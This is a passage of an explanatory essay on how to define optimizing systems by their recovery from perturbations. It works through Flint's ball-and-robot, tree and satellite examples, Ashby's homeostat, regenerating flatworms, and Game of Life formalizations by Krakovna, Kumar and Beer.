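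Researchers can sometimes find a common scale for different kinds of perturbation. *Phenotypic states become increasingly sensitive to perturbations near a bifurcation* describes experiments on a synthetic gene circuit with two stable states, one of which makes cells produce a lot of a fluorescent protein. The experimenters exposed cells to eight perturbations: heat, glucose, and weak and strong doses of salt, ethanol and a chemical called IPTG. They then measured what fraction of the cells had switched state. Heat and salt are measured in different units, but a single boundary between the two states' basins fitted the results for all eight perturbations, so they could be compared by how far they moved the cells towards that boundary. When the experimenters raised the concentration of another chemical, the boundary moved closer to the high-fluorescence state.

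This works because the perturbations all end up displacing the same few quantities, and the experimenters had a model of those quantities. The car has no such shared quantity, since a shove changes its position while a flipped bit changes how it responds to its position from then on.

Basin stability avoids part of the difficulty because a share has no units, so measuring x in feet instead of metres leaves the share of Q inside the basin unchanged. But the share can change under a nonlinear change of scale. In the forest model with a critical level of 10 per cent, 90 per cent of starting levels drawn evenly between zero and full cover lead back to the forest. If we instead draw the logarithm of the cover evenly, from 0.1 per cent to full cover, only a third do.

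The choice of Q also matters, as the table for A and B shows. Menck and colleagues advise choosing a region in which the share is typically above a sixth, so that the sampling error stays below a tenth of the value. This rule is sensible for getting accurate estimates, but it is unrelated to which disturbances the system is likely to meet. They checked a smaller region in their network study and found no qualitative difference. They also suggest that researchers could replace the uniform distribution over Q with a non-uniform distribution of perturbations. *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (2016) defines basin stability as the probability that the system stays in its basin given a stated distribution of perturbations.

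### Counting dimensions

The number of robust dimensions also depends on how we describe the system. Suppose a pipe joins two identical tanks, both filled to their target level of 10 centimetres. If someone pours 2 centimetres of water into either tank, both settle at 11, so the system has no robust dimensions when described by the level in each tank. If we instead describe it by the total amount of water and the difference between the levels, the difference is a robust dimension. For example, if someone moves 2 centimetres of water from the left tank to the right, the levels go to 8 and 12 and then return to 10.

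One commenter on Flint's essay imagined adding any number of dummy variables to a system's configuration space, along with a rule that resets them all to zero after every step. These extra robust dimensions make the basin of attraction as large as we like while the target set stays the same size, so any system can look like an arbitrarily powerful optimizer. The commenter also gave a less contrived case, a program that repeatedly sets a variable to 0. Giving the variable more digits enlarges the basin without making the program's task harder.

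Flint excludes the billiard table because it has no robust dimensions. If we attach twenty switches that always flip back to "off", we can define the target set as every arrangement with all the switches off and the balls anywhere. This set is about a millionth of the configuration space, and the system returns to it whichever switches we flip. Moving a ball doesn't take the system out of the set. The table with switches therefore counts as an optimizing system, even though the balls move as they did before.

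Flint can reject purely imaginary variables because he insists on describing a system by the physical arrangement of its atoms. But physical dummy variables are easy to find. A spring-loaded button on the side of the billiard table would be one. Another is the elasticity of the bottle cap, which has nothing to do with keeping the water in. The metal bar has an enormous number of such dimensions, one for each way its temperature can be uneven. The commenter who proposed the bar noted that it seems more robust than a capable AI agent, because removing a tiny piece of the bar won't stop it conducting heat, while removing a tiny piece of the agent's computer could disable the agent.

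One fix is to count only dimensions that are relevant to the target. For the target "all the water in the bottle", that rules out the cap's elasticity. It doesn't help when the target includes the dummy variables, as it does for the billiard table with switches. The commenter who raised the dummy variables suggested choosing the simplest configuration space that describes the system, but expected the answer still to depend on the observer's assumptions about what is simple. He wanted a guarantee that two observers who modelled a system differently would always agree to within a constant factor. Kolmogorov complexity has a guarantee of this kind. It measures how complex something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and changing the programming language changes that length by at most a fixed amount. The commenter thought that an equivalent for optimizing systems might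 well be impossible.

Another commenter pointed out that a tiny perturbation, such as flicking a switch that turns off an AI system, can stop a powerful optimizer from optimizing at all. The commenter argued that to measure the size of perturbations usefully, we must already know which parts of the system are doing the optimizing. Flint's definition was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

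## Do changes to the system's own parts count?

Flint's definition allows perturbations to the thing a system moves, such as pushing a ball back up its slope, and to the system's own parts, such as flicking an AI system's off switch. Some systems recover from almost any change to the thing they steer but almost no change to the part that does the steering, so whether they count as optimizers depends on whether we test their own parts.

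### The ball and the robot

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint calls the ball with a robot more robust than the ball alone, because a well-designed robot can get the ball past barriers and many other obstacles that gravity can't overcome.

But the robot also makes the system fragile in new ways. Very few microscopic changes would stop a ball from rolling downhill, whereas cutting a wire or flipping one bit of critical code could disable the robot.

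An inert robot does not stop the ball, though, because gravity still works. The table takes Flint's changes and adds some combinations of them.

| Change | Ball alone | Ball with robot |
|---|---|---|
| Move the ball elsewhere in the valley | Reaches the bottom | Reaches the bottom |
| Put up a barrier | Stops behind it | Reaches the bottom |
| Turn the ball into a cube | Stays on the slope | Probably reaches the bottom |
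| Disable the robot | Not applicable | Reaches the bottom |
| Disable the robot and put up a barrier | Not applicable | Stops behind the barrier |
| Flip a sign in the robot's code | Not applicable | Ends up at the highest point |

If the perturbation class allows only one change at a time, disabling the robot looks harmless. It does harm only when a barrier follows, and even then the system does no worse than the ball would have done alone. So a perturbation class that includes internal changes also has to specify whether they can be combined with external ones.

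The flipped sign is much worse than a broken robot, because a robot with a flipped sign still works and carries the ball to the highest point it can find.

### Destroying a system and retargeting it

Flint distinguishes perturbations that destroy the robot from perturbations that change its target. In both cases the system fails the recovery test from the first section, because it does not reach T. To tell them apart, we first make the internal change, then disturb the ball again and see whether the system now heads reliably for some other small set of outcomes.

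The effect of flipping a bit in the square-root program depends on which bit it is. In binary, 2 is written 10 and 3 is written 11, so flipping one bit retargets the program from √2 to √3. The new program recovers from any overwritten guess between 0 and 15, just as the old one did.

A bit flip can also change the step size while the formula stays the same. A typical computer stores the step size, 0.001, as 64 bits, one of which holds the sign. If that bit flips, the program adds the slope instead of subtracting it, so it climbs the function instead of descending. From a guess of 1, it moves to 0, where the function has a local peak, and stops there after about 2,600 steps. It returns to 0 if the guess is overwritten with any value between −√2 and √2, but a guess outside that range grows until the numbers overflow. The program therefore has a new target, with a much narrower basin than before.

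Of the other 63 bits, 56 can flip without preventing the program from reaching √2, although one of them makes it take about 65,000 times as long. Five make the steps so small that the guess never gets close enough to satisfy the stopping rule. Two make the steps so large that the program crashes. The perturbation class "flip one randomly chosen bit of the step size early in the run" therefore includes flips with effects ranging from nothing visible to a complete reversal, and the program recovers in 56 of 64 cases, or 87.5 per cent.

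Retargeting is a problem for Flint's definition, which requires the system to keep heading for the *same* target set. Read strictly, the definition treats changing a robot's target as just as much of a failure as wrecking the robot. A robot that anyone can redirect by editing its memory would then count as less robust than one with a fixed goal. But Flint also suggests that these changes may point towards something like the concept of an agent. Someone who can find the right changes can make the system pursue their own goals, and so, as he puts it, navigate between basins.

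He avoids a contradiction by measuring retargetability separately from robustness. To keep the two measures separate, we would have to exclude retargeting changes from the perturbations used to test robustness. But we can identify a retargeting change only by making it and watching where the system goes. And if we also excluded every change that destroys the system, no system could fail the test.

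Retargeting a robot also raises the question of whether it is still the same optimizer. Flint discussed this problem in testing one robot on many tasks, such as putting a vase in different places. Each task requires different coordinates in the robot's memory, so strictly speaking we test a slightly different object each time. He suggested an "agent schema", a function that takes a goal and returns an object that pursues it. On that view, flipping the 2 to a 3 replaces one member of a family of programs with another.

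### The tree

The tree in Flint's example grows inside a sealed cube of space, 100 metres on each side, with soil below and air above. It recovers even if someone saws through the base of the trunk, he says, because it will put up a new one. (Many broadleaved trees, such as willow and hazel, do this. Most conifers don't, so the verdict for this cut depends on the species.)

Flint thinks a tree has no separate steering part for the cut to damage. He considers two candidates, natural selection and the tree's DNA. Natural selection explains how there came to be a tree, but it isn't located anywhere in the cube and doesn't drive this particular tree's growth. DNA is a better candidate, since it stays the same throughout the tree's life and microscopic changes to it can disable the tree. But every cell has its own copy, so damage to a few copies is unlikely to matter. A strand of DNA also does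 nothing without the cell's machinery to make proteins and the rest of the tree to collect water and energy.

A commenter was not persuaded that this makes the tree any less of an agent. The tree presumably still has to model its surroundings to some extent. It grows branches towards light and roots towards water, and it drops its leaves when the season turns. The commenter did not think it was obviously relevant whether one distinct part does all this.

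If Flint is right, the distinction between internal and external perturbations breaks down for a tree, because cutting off a branch damages both what grows and what does the growing. We can still separate the tree from its surroundings, and whether we disturb only the surroundings can reverse a ranking. If we may only move soil or add obstacles, the robot can plausibly recover about as well as the tree. If we may also cut pieces off, the tree recovers far better. Flint remarked in 2020 that no man-made system could recover from dismemberment to the extent that a tree can.

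### Is brittleness the mark of an optimizer?

The contrast between the robot and the tree suggests a definition that one commenter on Flint's essay considered. A system contains an optimizer if it is robust to changes in the thing it steers and brittle to changes in the part that steers. The robot fits this well, because we can move the ball almost anywhere but can hardly change the robot's code without making it fail. The proposal would also locate the optimizer within the system, which Flint's definition doesn't attempt.

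The commenter decided on reflection that brittleness was a useful heuristic but not a reliable definition, and gave a counterexample. A well-built AI that maximizes some quantity should keep working if one of its servers goes down or some data on a hard drive is corrupted, and ideally it would even survive minor bugs in its own source code. Such an AI is not brittle, but it still seems to be what optimizes the rest of the world.

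A modified version of Flint's robot illustrates the same point. Suppose that three identical computers control the robot, and that it makes whichever movement at least two of them agree on. A flipped bit in one computer then makes no difference. If each computer goes wrong on one day in 100, independently of the others, two or more go wrong together on only about three days in 10,000. The robot moves the ball exactly as it did before. It would be strange to say that the robot was an optimizer with one computer but stopped being one when it got two more.

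Flint agreed with the commenter. He replied that duality, his measure of how far a system splits into a part that steers and a part that is steered, is not a good measure of whether the system contains something like an AI. Most AI systems of the time were highly dualistic, because they ran on hardware that the rest of the world mostly left undisturbed, and he thought such designs tend to be brittle. He wanted the core of an AI to tend to return to a stable configuration after a disturbance, which goes beyond hardening the AI to make disturbances unlikely. He expected this to require a significant shift in how people think about AI, away from picturing an agent separate from its world.

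Hardening provides resistance, as a cap keeps water in a shaken bottle, but Flint's definition requires recovery. The three computers show the difference. If one goes wrong and stays wrong, the other two outvote it, but a fault in a second computer can then defeat the system. If the majority also copy their memory into the faulty computer, the system has three good computers again. It can then survive any number of faults that are far enough apart, much as the ball can survive any number of pushes if it has time to roll back down between them.

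### Where the system ends

All of this assumes that we know which parts belong to the system. The reader who proposed the one-way bottle cap used Flint's satellite to show how much depends on which parts we include.

Flint says that a satellite is not an optimizing system, because it doesn't return to its old orbit after a nudge. A reader pointed out that air resistance and sunlight pressure gradually slow a satellite, so it eventually falls. If the target is "a scorched pile of junk on the surface of the Earth", the satellite behaves like a ball in a valley. It comes down after almost any nudge, unless the nudge is large enough to throw it out of orbit altogether. Drag is then part of the system's mechanism, and a thruster that pushed the satellite back up would be a perturbation.

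Many satellites do have thrusters to keep them in their assigned orbits. If the thrusters belong to the system and the assigned orbit is the target, the satellite is again an optimizing system, but drag is now the perturbation it recovers from. The same spacecraft, moving in the same way, fits both descriptions. It can also satisfy them in turn, since it will hold its orbit until its fuel runs out and then fall. If we judge a system only up to some stated time, as Flint suggests, the choice of time would therefore determine which target this satellite has.

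The reader treated the billiard table similarly. Without friction or energy loss in collisions, the balls would keep bouncing until each had dropped into a pocket. (She allowed that some might get stuck in a repeating pattern, and suggested a robot to nudge them out of it.) So we could say that the table tends towards having every ball in a pocket and that friction is a perturbation that usually stops it from getting there. Flint's definition requires a tendency to evolve towards the target but does not explicitly require reaching it. On her reading, the table might have been an optimizing system all along, even though it never optimizes anything. The recovery test from the first section rules this out by requiring the system to reach the target within a stated time.

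Flint has a partial defence, because he insists on studying closed physical systems. Friction is part of how a real billiard table behaves when nobody interferes, and so is drag on a satellite, if the system includes the thin air it flies through. If a perturbation is a change that the undisturbed system would not have produced, friction and drag don't count, and only something like a hand reaching in would.

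In a closed system that contains everything, every perturbation changes one of the system's own parts. To ask about changes to the *steering* part, we have to draw a second boundary inside the first. The robot's casing is an obvious choice. On the satellite, we could draw the boundary around the thrusters, the thrusters and the navigation computer, or the whole craft. A failed solar panel is an internal perturbation if we choose the whole craft, but an external one if we choose only the thrusters.

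### Taking a part away

Removal is the most extreme change we can make to a part, and it is useful as a test because we don't have to decide how much to change. The definitions that Filan criticized in 2018 work this way. They compare the outcome with what would have happened without the system, or with its parts scrambled, and so they count a bottle cap and a liver as optimizers. Flint adds the example of a car's fuel pump. Removing the pump stops the car, but that doesn't make it the "engine of locomotion".

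Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, proposed the opposite test in a comment on Flint's essay. An object solves a task if adding it to the task's environment turns the whole into an optimizing system for the task's target. Taken literally, this test gives the wrong answer for Flint's robot, because the valley and the ball already form an optimizing system without it. Shah also grades performance by speed and by robustness to perturbations, and the robot improves performance by those measures once somebody builds a barrier.

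Shah did not want to call an accounting program an optimizing AI, even though the program and its user together form an optimizing system for correct accounts, and adding the program would therefore solve the task. He suggested requiring that the system be robust to perturbations in the user's behaviour. The accounting system fails this test, because the accounts will come out wrong if the user starts typing in random figures. The test perturbs one of the system's own parts and shows that the outcome depends on it.

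Filan later found a case in which removal fails in the opposite way, by missing something that is plainly optimizing. He adapted it from Frankfurt cases, which concern moral responsibility and are named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In one such case, Alice decides to shoot Bob and does. Unknown to her, a neuroscientist had put a chip in her brain that would have made her shoot him if she had decided not to. She could not have avoided shooting Bob, but she still seems responsible, since the chip never did anything.

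In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines himself playing Go, thinking through the consequences of each move and choosing moves that make him more likely to win. Shin Jinseo, one of the best players in the world, is standing behind him without his knowledge and will take over if Filan starts playing terribly, dies, or vanishes. Suppose Filan would win this game 60 per cent of the time and Shin 99 per cent. Removing Filan then makes his side more likely to win, so a definition based on removal implies that he is not optimizing for a win, and even makes him look like he is optimizing for a loss.

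Filan thinks Flint's definition gets the case right, though perhaps only if his opponent is weaker than he is. If someone moves a few stones during the game, Filan will look for winning moves from the new position. The definition requires the game to tend towards a win from many different positions, which it will do against a weaker opponent but not against a stronger one.

Removing parts one at a time may not show what a system's success depends on. If the system includes Shin, it survives the loss of Filan, as the well-built AI survives the loss of a server. We would have to remove both players to see that the winning moves depend on someone choosing them. The robot in the valley also has a backup, since gravity will take the ball to the bottom if the robot breaks down.

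One reply to Filan doubted the counterexample. If he really wants his side to win, he falls short as an optimizer by not letting Shin play. But he might instead want to win by himself, or to have fun, and be optimizing well for that. The reply admitted that the same reasoning could describe anybody as optimizing perfectly for doing exactly what they do. To prevent that, it would allow only goals with a simple description.

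That still leaves people who are mistaken about their situation, as Filan is about Shin. The reply's example is another Alice, who has spent her life in a room with one button. People outside have given her every kind of evidence that the button creates nice paintings, but it destroys them. She presses it regularly because she likes paintings. Taking her away would save paintings, but it would be absurd to conclude that she aims to destroy them.

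The reply's remedy is to consider all the situations Alice might have been in, given her evidence, since the button would have created paintings in most of them. But this requires a probability for each situation. If we use the same probabilities for everyone, people with other beliefs will look foolish. If we use Alice's own, we first have to find out what they are. The situations and their probabilities are a perturbation class with a distribution over it, so this choice is a familiar one.

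### A machine that survives a reversed connection

A flipped sign makes Flint's robot carry the ball uphill. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, built a machine called the homeostat that could recover from much the same kind of change. He described it in *Design for a Brain* (1952).

According to Strix Research, a website with notes on Ashby's book, the machine had four units, each with a magnet that could turn. A wire on the magnet dipped into a trough of water with an electrode at each end, and picked up a voltage that depended on the magnet's position. An electronic valve turned this voltage into a current roughly proportional to the magnet's distance from the centre. The current went to coils in the other three units, where it pushed their magnets one way or the other. An operator could set the direction and strength of each connection by hand.

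A connection could also run through a uniselector, a rotary switch that steps to another setting when a magnet strays too far. The switch keeps stepping until the magnets settle, without any information about which setting will help.

Strix Research describes an experiment in which three units drove each other in a ring. Unit 1 drove unit 2 through a uniselector, unit 2 drove unit 3 through a connection that the operator set by hand, and unit 3 drove unit 1 in the opposite direction. When the operator pushed unit 1 down, the effect travelled round the ring and came back as an upward push, so the machine was stable. Then the operator reversed the connection between units 2 and 3, so a downward push came back as another downward push and the displacement grew. The uniselector between units 1 and 2 stepped through its settings until one made the machine stable again.

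A simplified model shows why this works. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the positions of the three magnets, and suppose that each returns to the centre by itself at rate 1 but also responds to the unit before it:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ − 1.5x₃

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + ax₁

dx₃/dt = −x₃ + bx₂

Here a is the strength of the connection the uniselector controls, and b is the strength of the one the operator sets. With a = b = 1.5, any displacement dies away in shrinking oscillations. If the operator changes b to −1.5, a displacement eventually grows by about 65 per cent per unit of time. The model is then stable only if a lies between about −3.56 and 0.44. If the uniselector's settings are spread evenly between −3 and 3, about 57 per cent of them make the model stable, so a blind search should not take long.

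The homeostat changes a different connection from the one the operator reversed, which stays reversed. A setting of a = −1.5 would work because the two reversals cancel out. If the target set consists of states in which the magnets rest near the centre, whatever the wiring, the homeostat has recovered, but it hasn't if the target set also requires the original wiring. The uniselector, the part that searches for new settings, is brittle. If someone had jammed it before the operator reversed the connection, the homeostat would not have recovered.

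### A worm with a new target

Living things can both recover from internal damage and be retargeted. Planarians are freshwater flatworms that regrow missing parts. A piece cut from the middle of one normally grows a head at the front and a tail at the back. Like Flint's tree, planarians can lose a large part of themselves and still reach the target.

Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017), in *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, changed what the worms regrow by soaking trunk fragments for a few days in octanol, which blocks the channels through which neighbouring cells pass electrical signals. About a quarter of the fragments grew a head at each end, and nearly all the others grew into normal-looking worms. But when the researchers cut the normal-looking worms again, in plain water, two-headed worms appeared in about the same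 proportion. The researchers traced the change to the pattern of voltages across the worm's cells. When they restored that pattern, the worms went back to regrowing a single head.

If the target is a worm with one head, untreated worms recover from the cut almost every time, and treated worms that look normal recover about three times in four. If the target is a worm with either one head or two, the treatment barely changes the recovery rate. The untreated worms and the normal-looking treated worms had the same anatomy, so without cutting them, no one would have had reason to think their targets differed.

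Flint thought that retargeting a tree would take the same genetic edit in all of its cells. The flatworm's target changed without any genetic edit, but the researchers bathed the whole fragment in octanol, which is not the microscopic change that Flint's measure of retargetability requires.

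## What happens when perturbations must come from the same world, as in the Game of Life?

Flint requires closed systems, but in his tests something outside the system always shoves the ball, nudges the satellite or saws through the tree. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar, 2021) formalizes his idea and requires the perturbation to belong to the same world as the system it perturbs.

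The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, runs in steps on an endless grid of square cells, each either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies.

Nothing else happens in Life, and no step is random. *Conway's Game of Life is Omniperiodic* (2023) describes how a random start typically leads to a burst of chaotic activity that settles into small patterns. Those that no longer change are called still lifes, and the simplest is the block, a 2 × 2 square of live cells. A glider is a group of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps.

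### Patterns, contexts and masks

For Krakovna and Kumar, a pattern is a state of the whole grid. An agent is a pattern with finitely many live cells. Its surroundings, which they call a context, are also a pattern, so agent and surroundings are made of the same stuff, and the definition needs a rule for putting one inside the other. This is the job of the mask, which marks the cells that the agent takes over. Instantiating a pattern p in a context c produces a starting board, c(p):

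c(p) = p on the cells the mask covers, and c on all the others

By default the mask covers the agent's live cells and every cell that touches one. For a block this is a 4 × 4 square. The mask matters only at the start, and after that Life's rules apply to the whole board.

A property P is a set of boards, and a run achieves P if the board belongs to P at some step. Then *p is robust for P within C* if, for every context c in the set C, the run that starts from c(p) achieves P. In the terms of the recovery test, P is the target set and C is the perturbation class. The definition sets no time limit. It also has no version that requires success in only a share of the contexts, so p fails if the run from even one context in C does not achieve P.

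Krakovna and Kumar's main example is the eater, a still life that can destroy an approaching glider and then return to its own shape. It is robust for the target "the eater alone on the board" within contexts that contain only gliders heading towards it. They call a glider on a collision course an embedded perturbation, because it replaces a change made from outside the game. A commenter on their post pointed out that the eater can only destroy gliders that arrive along a particular diagonal. A glider that misses the eater does it no harm but flies on forever, so the board never contains the eater alone and the eater fails the test.

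A pattern can achieve some properties very easily. For any pattern p, if P contains every board with p in its place, whatever surrounds it, then p achieves P in every context, because the starting board is already in P. A stricter definition would require the board to stay in P from some step onwards. The two definitions agree whenever a board can never leave P after entering it, as with a block alone on the board.

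### What an outside hand could still do

This definition leaves out changes made from outside in the middle of a run, as Krakovna and Kumar acknowledge. The omission might seem not to matter for a single change because, as Kosoy noted, the next board depends only on the present one, so changing a cell at step 100 is equivalent to starting a new run from the changed board.

But the definition may never test the changed board. The default mask fills in all the agent's live cells and clears the cells around them, so no run can begin with part of the block missing or with a stray live cell touching it. Something in the context has to cause such a change later.

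Someone editing the board from outside can make changes that could never arise within the Game of Life. They can change a cell in the middle of a large pattern directly, whereas anything in the pattern's surroundings has to work its way in from the edge, because a cell responds only to its eight neighbours. They can also switch on a cell at a glider's tail. On an otherwise empty board, nothing that starts well behind the glider can catch up with it, because nothing in Life can advance into empty space along the glider's diagonal faster than the glider does. An outside edit can even produce a Garden of Eden in mid-run, which is a board that no earlier board leads to.

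One commenter thought the two kinds of perturbation were not fundamentally different, since we can always enlarge the configuration space to include the experimenter. But an experimenter inside Life would be a pattern of cells, with the same limits as a glider.

### The analogies with Flint's cases

Krakovna and Kumar matched four of Flint's cases with things in Life.

| Flint's case | Counterpart in Life | Reason | Optimizing system? |
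|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Block | It stays put, but is easily perturbed out of its shape | No |
| Satellite | Glider | Other patterns can redirect it, and it does not go back to its old path | No |
| Ball in a valley | Eater | It ends up alone on the board from a variety of starts | Yes |
| Ball with a robot | A "mobile eater", so far hypothetical, that looks for patterns to consume | It would cope with more starts than the eater does | Yes |

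At first they also counted the empty board as an optimizing system, because one or two live cells added to it die in the next step and leave it empty again. Then they noticed that every finite pattern can recover in the same way. A stray cell far from a block dies just as it would on an empty board, so the block with its empty surroundings recovers too. They corrected the post and added that a criterion that lets in every finite pattern is not very interesting.

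One commenter was willing to count all of these perturbations. Suppose two planets 20 light years from Earth are about to collide. They will collide whatever people on Earth do, so the universe as a whole reliably reaches the outcome "those two planets have collided". The commenter regards Earth and the planets as independent systems that should be analysed separately. A stray cell and a distant eater are independent in the same sense. But separating the systems works only if we can tell where one stops affecting the other, which is the same difficulty as in the example of the billiard table with switches.

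Leaving the empty board out of the list does not change the definition, though. The definition tells us only whether p is robust for P within C, so the table's yes or no needs a further step. Krakovna and Kumar think a pattern seems more like an optimizing system when C is larger and P is smaller. They leave open how to measure the size of either, and mention counting the set's members, counting live cells and Kolmogorov complexity as possibilities. So the block's "no" depends on a judgement about which contexts matter.

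### The block, cell by cell

The block is small enough for us to check by hand what happens when a single cell changes.

Switching off one of the block's four cells leaves three live cells. Each has two live neighbours, so it stays alive. The missing cell has three live neighbours, so it comes back after one step and restores the block.

Another perturbation switches on one of the 12 dead cells that touch the block. Eight of these lie along its sides, and a live cell there gives two of the block's cells a fourth live neighbour, which kills them. The number of live cells stays at five for one step, then falls to three, two and zero. The other four lie at the corners. A live cell there kills the nearest cell of the block and then dies itself, but two new cells come alive beside the gap, leaving a five-cell still life called a boat.

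The ring beyond that has 20 cells. Opposite each side of the block, two of these cells lead to a beehive, a still life of six cells. Either one brings two dead cells to life beside the block, making a 2 × 3 rectangle, which becomes a beehive at the next step. The cells at either end of these pairs bring only one dead cell to life, and it touches the block's side, so the block dies as before. This is a tiny embedded perturbation, in which no live cell in the context touches the block at the start, but one does a step later. A stray cell at any of the ring's four corners, or anywhere further out, dies without affecting anything.

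| Cell changed | Number of cells | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One of the block's own | 4 | Block again after one step |
| Touching a side | 8 | Nothing left after four steps |
| Touching a corner | 4 | Boat after one step |
| Next ring, opposite a side | 8 | Beehive after two steps |
| Next ring, beside those | 8 | Nothing left after five steps |
| Next ring, at a corner | 4 | Stray cell dies, block unaffected |
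| Anywhere further out | All the rest | Stray cell dies, block unaffected |

Vidunas and Vaicekauskas (2025), in *Conway's game "Life" perturbed*, also count 28 cells where a change turns the block into something else.

The share of changes that the block survives therefore depends almost entirely on how far from the block we allow changes. It is 4 out of 4 if we change only the block's own cells, and 0 out of 12 if we change only the cells that touch it. If we change any cell within two cells of the block, including its own, the share is 8 out of 36, or 22 per cent. On a board of 100 × 100 cells, with the block well away from the edge, it is 9,972 out of 10,000. Making the board larger brings the share as close to 100 per cent as we like, because it adds only changes that never reach the block. Even among the 8 changes that the block survives in the 36-cell case, it repairs itself after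 only 4, and the other 4 never affect it.

The block's ability to recover from changes to its own cells is also limited. If we switch off any two cells at once, each of the remaining two has only one neighbour, so the block is gone at the next step. But if we switch off only one cell at every step, the block keeps repairing itself indefinitely.

The score also depends on the target. If we accept any still life with at least one live cell, the boats and beehives count as successes and the score within two cells rises from 8 to 20 out of 36. If we also accept the empty board, the score is 36 out of 36.

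Krakovna and Kumar use this by fixing C and looking for the smallest P that p achieves in every context in C, which they call the minimal property. They relate it to a behavioural objective, the goal that a system appears to have based on what it does in a set of situations. When C is the 20 contexts with one live cell in the second ring, the block's minimal property contains six boards: the block, the empty board and four beehives, one for each side. If C contains only the four corner cells, the minimal property is the block alone, so the block's apparent goal depends on which contexts we choose.

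### Experiments on other patterns

In *Resilient Life* (2020), Cika, Cohen and colleagues perturbed many Life patterns and found that resilience is rare, though some structural features improve it. According to a reader's online notes on the paper, they switched one or two cells on, or one or two cells off, then checked whether the result was identical to the original, whether it was a larger pattern that included the original, and how much the two overlapped.

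The overlap measure was a cosine, which gives partial credit. A cosine is usually computed as the number of live cells two patterns share, divided by the square root of the product of their live-cell counts. A block that recovers fully scores 1. If it becomes a boat, it keeps three of its four cells and scores 3/√20, or about 0.67. If it becomes a beehive, it keeps two and scores about 0.41.

Still lifes that ranked high on one measure rarely ranked high on the others, and none was the most resilient to more than one type of perturbation. The block is consistent with this, since it always survives losing one cell but never survives losing two. In most cases the patterns settled within two steps. Symmetry did not help, but patterns in which about half the cells were alive seemed more resilient.

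The most thorough experiment is in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, where Randall Beer (2014) studied which surroundings a glider can meet without ceasing to be a glider. He counted the dead cells that touch its live cells as part of the glider, since it can't move properly unless they are dead. Defined this way, the glider occupies the same cells as Krakovna and Kumar's default mask. The 24 cells around it can be alive or dead in 2²⁴ (16,777,216) combinations.

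Beer tried every combination of live and dead surrounding cells on each of the glider's two basic shapes, the wedge and the rocket, and ran Life for one step. The wedge survived 72,440 combinations and the rocket 22,496, so 99.57 per cent were lethal to the wedge and 99.87 per cent to the rocket.

Even these small shares would be smaller under a stricter test, because Beer counted a glider as surviving if any kind of glider remained. Of the 72,440 surroundings that the wedge survived, 43,008, or 59 per cent, reversed its direction of travel. Another 21,112 kept its direction but put it out of step with its usual cycle. Only 8,320 left it doing exactly what it would have done in empty space. The wedge therefore reaches the target from one combination in 232 if the target is any glider, but from only about one in 2,000 if the target is the same glider on its original course and schedule.

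These figures also reflect a harsh perturbation class. With every combination given equal weight, an average of 12 of the 24 surrounding cells are alive, which is a dense crowd by Life's standards. A gentler class gives a very different result. Vidunas and Vaicekauskas looked at single-cell changes and found that, averaged over its shapes, a glider has 32 cells at which a change turns it into something else. It survives a change to any other cell on the board. (They treat a glider that has turned or moved as the same pattern.)

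A follow-up by Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024), *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, reached the same map of surroundings and responses without testing the surroundings one by one. It represents the glider as a network of 352 cell updates, each of which helps make others possible, and uses this network to work out what the glider can withstand. It also adds a second ring of surrounding cells, because a moving glider takes over cells whose next state depends on that ring. Of all the combinations of surrounding cells with a glider in the middle, only about one in 786 still has a glider after one step.

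Modellers usually set the limits of survival from outside, for example by declaring a simulated cell dead when some chemical falls below a chosen level. Beer and colleagues stress that the glider's limits follow from its own organization. This removes the arbitrary choice of how much disturbance a glider should tolerate. But someone still had to decide that a glider that has turned round counts as surviving, and that the test should include every combination of states of the surrounding grid cells.

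### Retargeting from inside

When its surroundings turn a glider around, the glider in a sense has a new target. Krakovna and Kumar also define retargetability in Life. A pattern p is retargetable for a set of properties G if there is a single set of contexts C such that, for each property in G, some small change to p gives a pattern that is robust for that property within C.

One of their examples is a glider gun, a pattern that keeps emitting gliders. Rotating the gun makes it fire into a different quarter of the board. The rotation changes many cells, so it counts as small only if we measure a change by how simple it is to describe. Their other example is a Turing machine, a simple kind of general-purpose computer, built out of Life patterns. Writing a different input on its tape is a small change by any of their measures, and it makes the machine produce a different output.

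They suspect that a pattern can't easily be both robust and retargetable. If a small change to the tape gives the machine a new target, a context that makes that change, perhaps with a well-aimed glider, will stop the machine from reaching the old one. Flint could avoid this conflict by measuring the two separately, which requires sorting perturbations into those that retarget and those that don't. In Life, changes that retarget the machine arrive in the same way as changes that break it, so anyone who wants to call the machine robust has to leave the retargeting contexts out of C.

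### Does any pattern recover from every single-cell change?

The empty board trivially recovers from every single-cell change. According to a commenter on the post, whether any other finite pattern does was an open problem in 2021, and it seems to have remained one. Vidunas and Vaicekauskas call the existence of "immortal" patterns the foremost challenge of their version of Life, in which a cell very occasionally flips by itself after the board has settled. An immortal pattern would never turn into anything else. They also allow for immortal sets, whose members turn only into one another. The target would then be the whole set, and the system would return to it after every single-cell change.

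The nine most common patterns in the Game of Life make up about 99 per cent of the objects that random starts leave behind, and none comes close to being immortal. Each has between 25 and 52 cells where a change turns it into something else, and two of the smallest patterns have 25. A second change sometimes undoes the first. For example, after a change turns a block into a boat, two of the 33 harmful changes to the boat turn it back into a block. But for each of the nine, some sequence of changes leads to an empty board.

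They also searched small boards whose opposite edges join up, from 5 × 5 to 10 × 10 cells, mainly by starting from a block and following every pattern that successive changes could produce. The only immortal pattern they found was the empty board. This is weak evidence about large boards, because a pattern that repairs itself would presumably need room for the machinery to do it.

The same commenter sketched a pattern that might recover from a narrower class of perturbation, a single incoming glider. Its wall would collapse predictably wherever a glider hit, triggering construction equipment inside to rebuild it. Repairs would be so slow that even two gliders a million steps apart could destroy the pattern. The commenter thought a more promising design would clear the surrounding space and fill it with copies of itself, so that when one copy exploded its neighbours would replace it and the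 population would survive.

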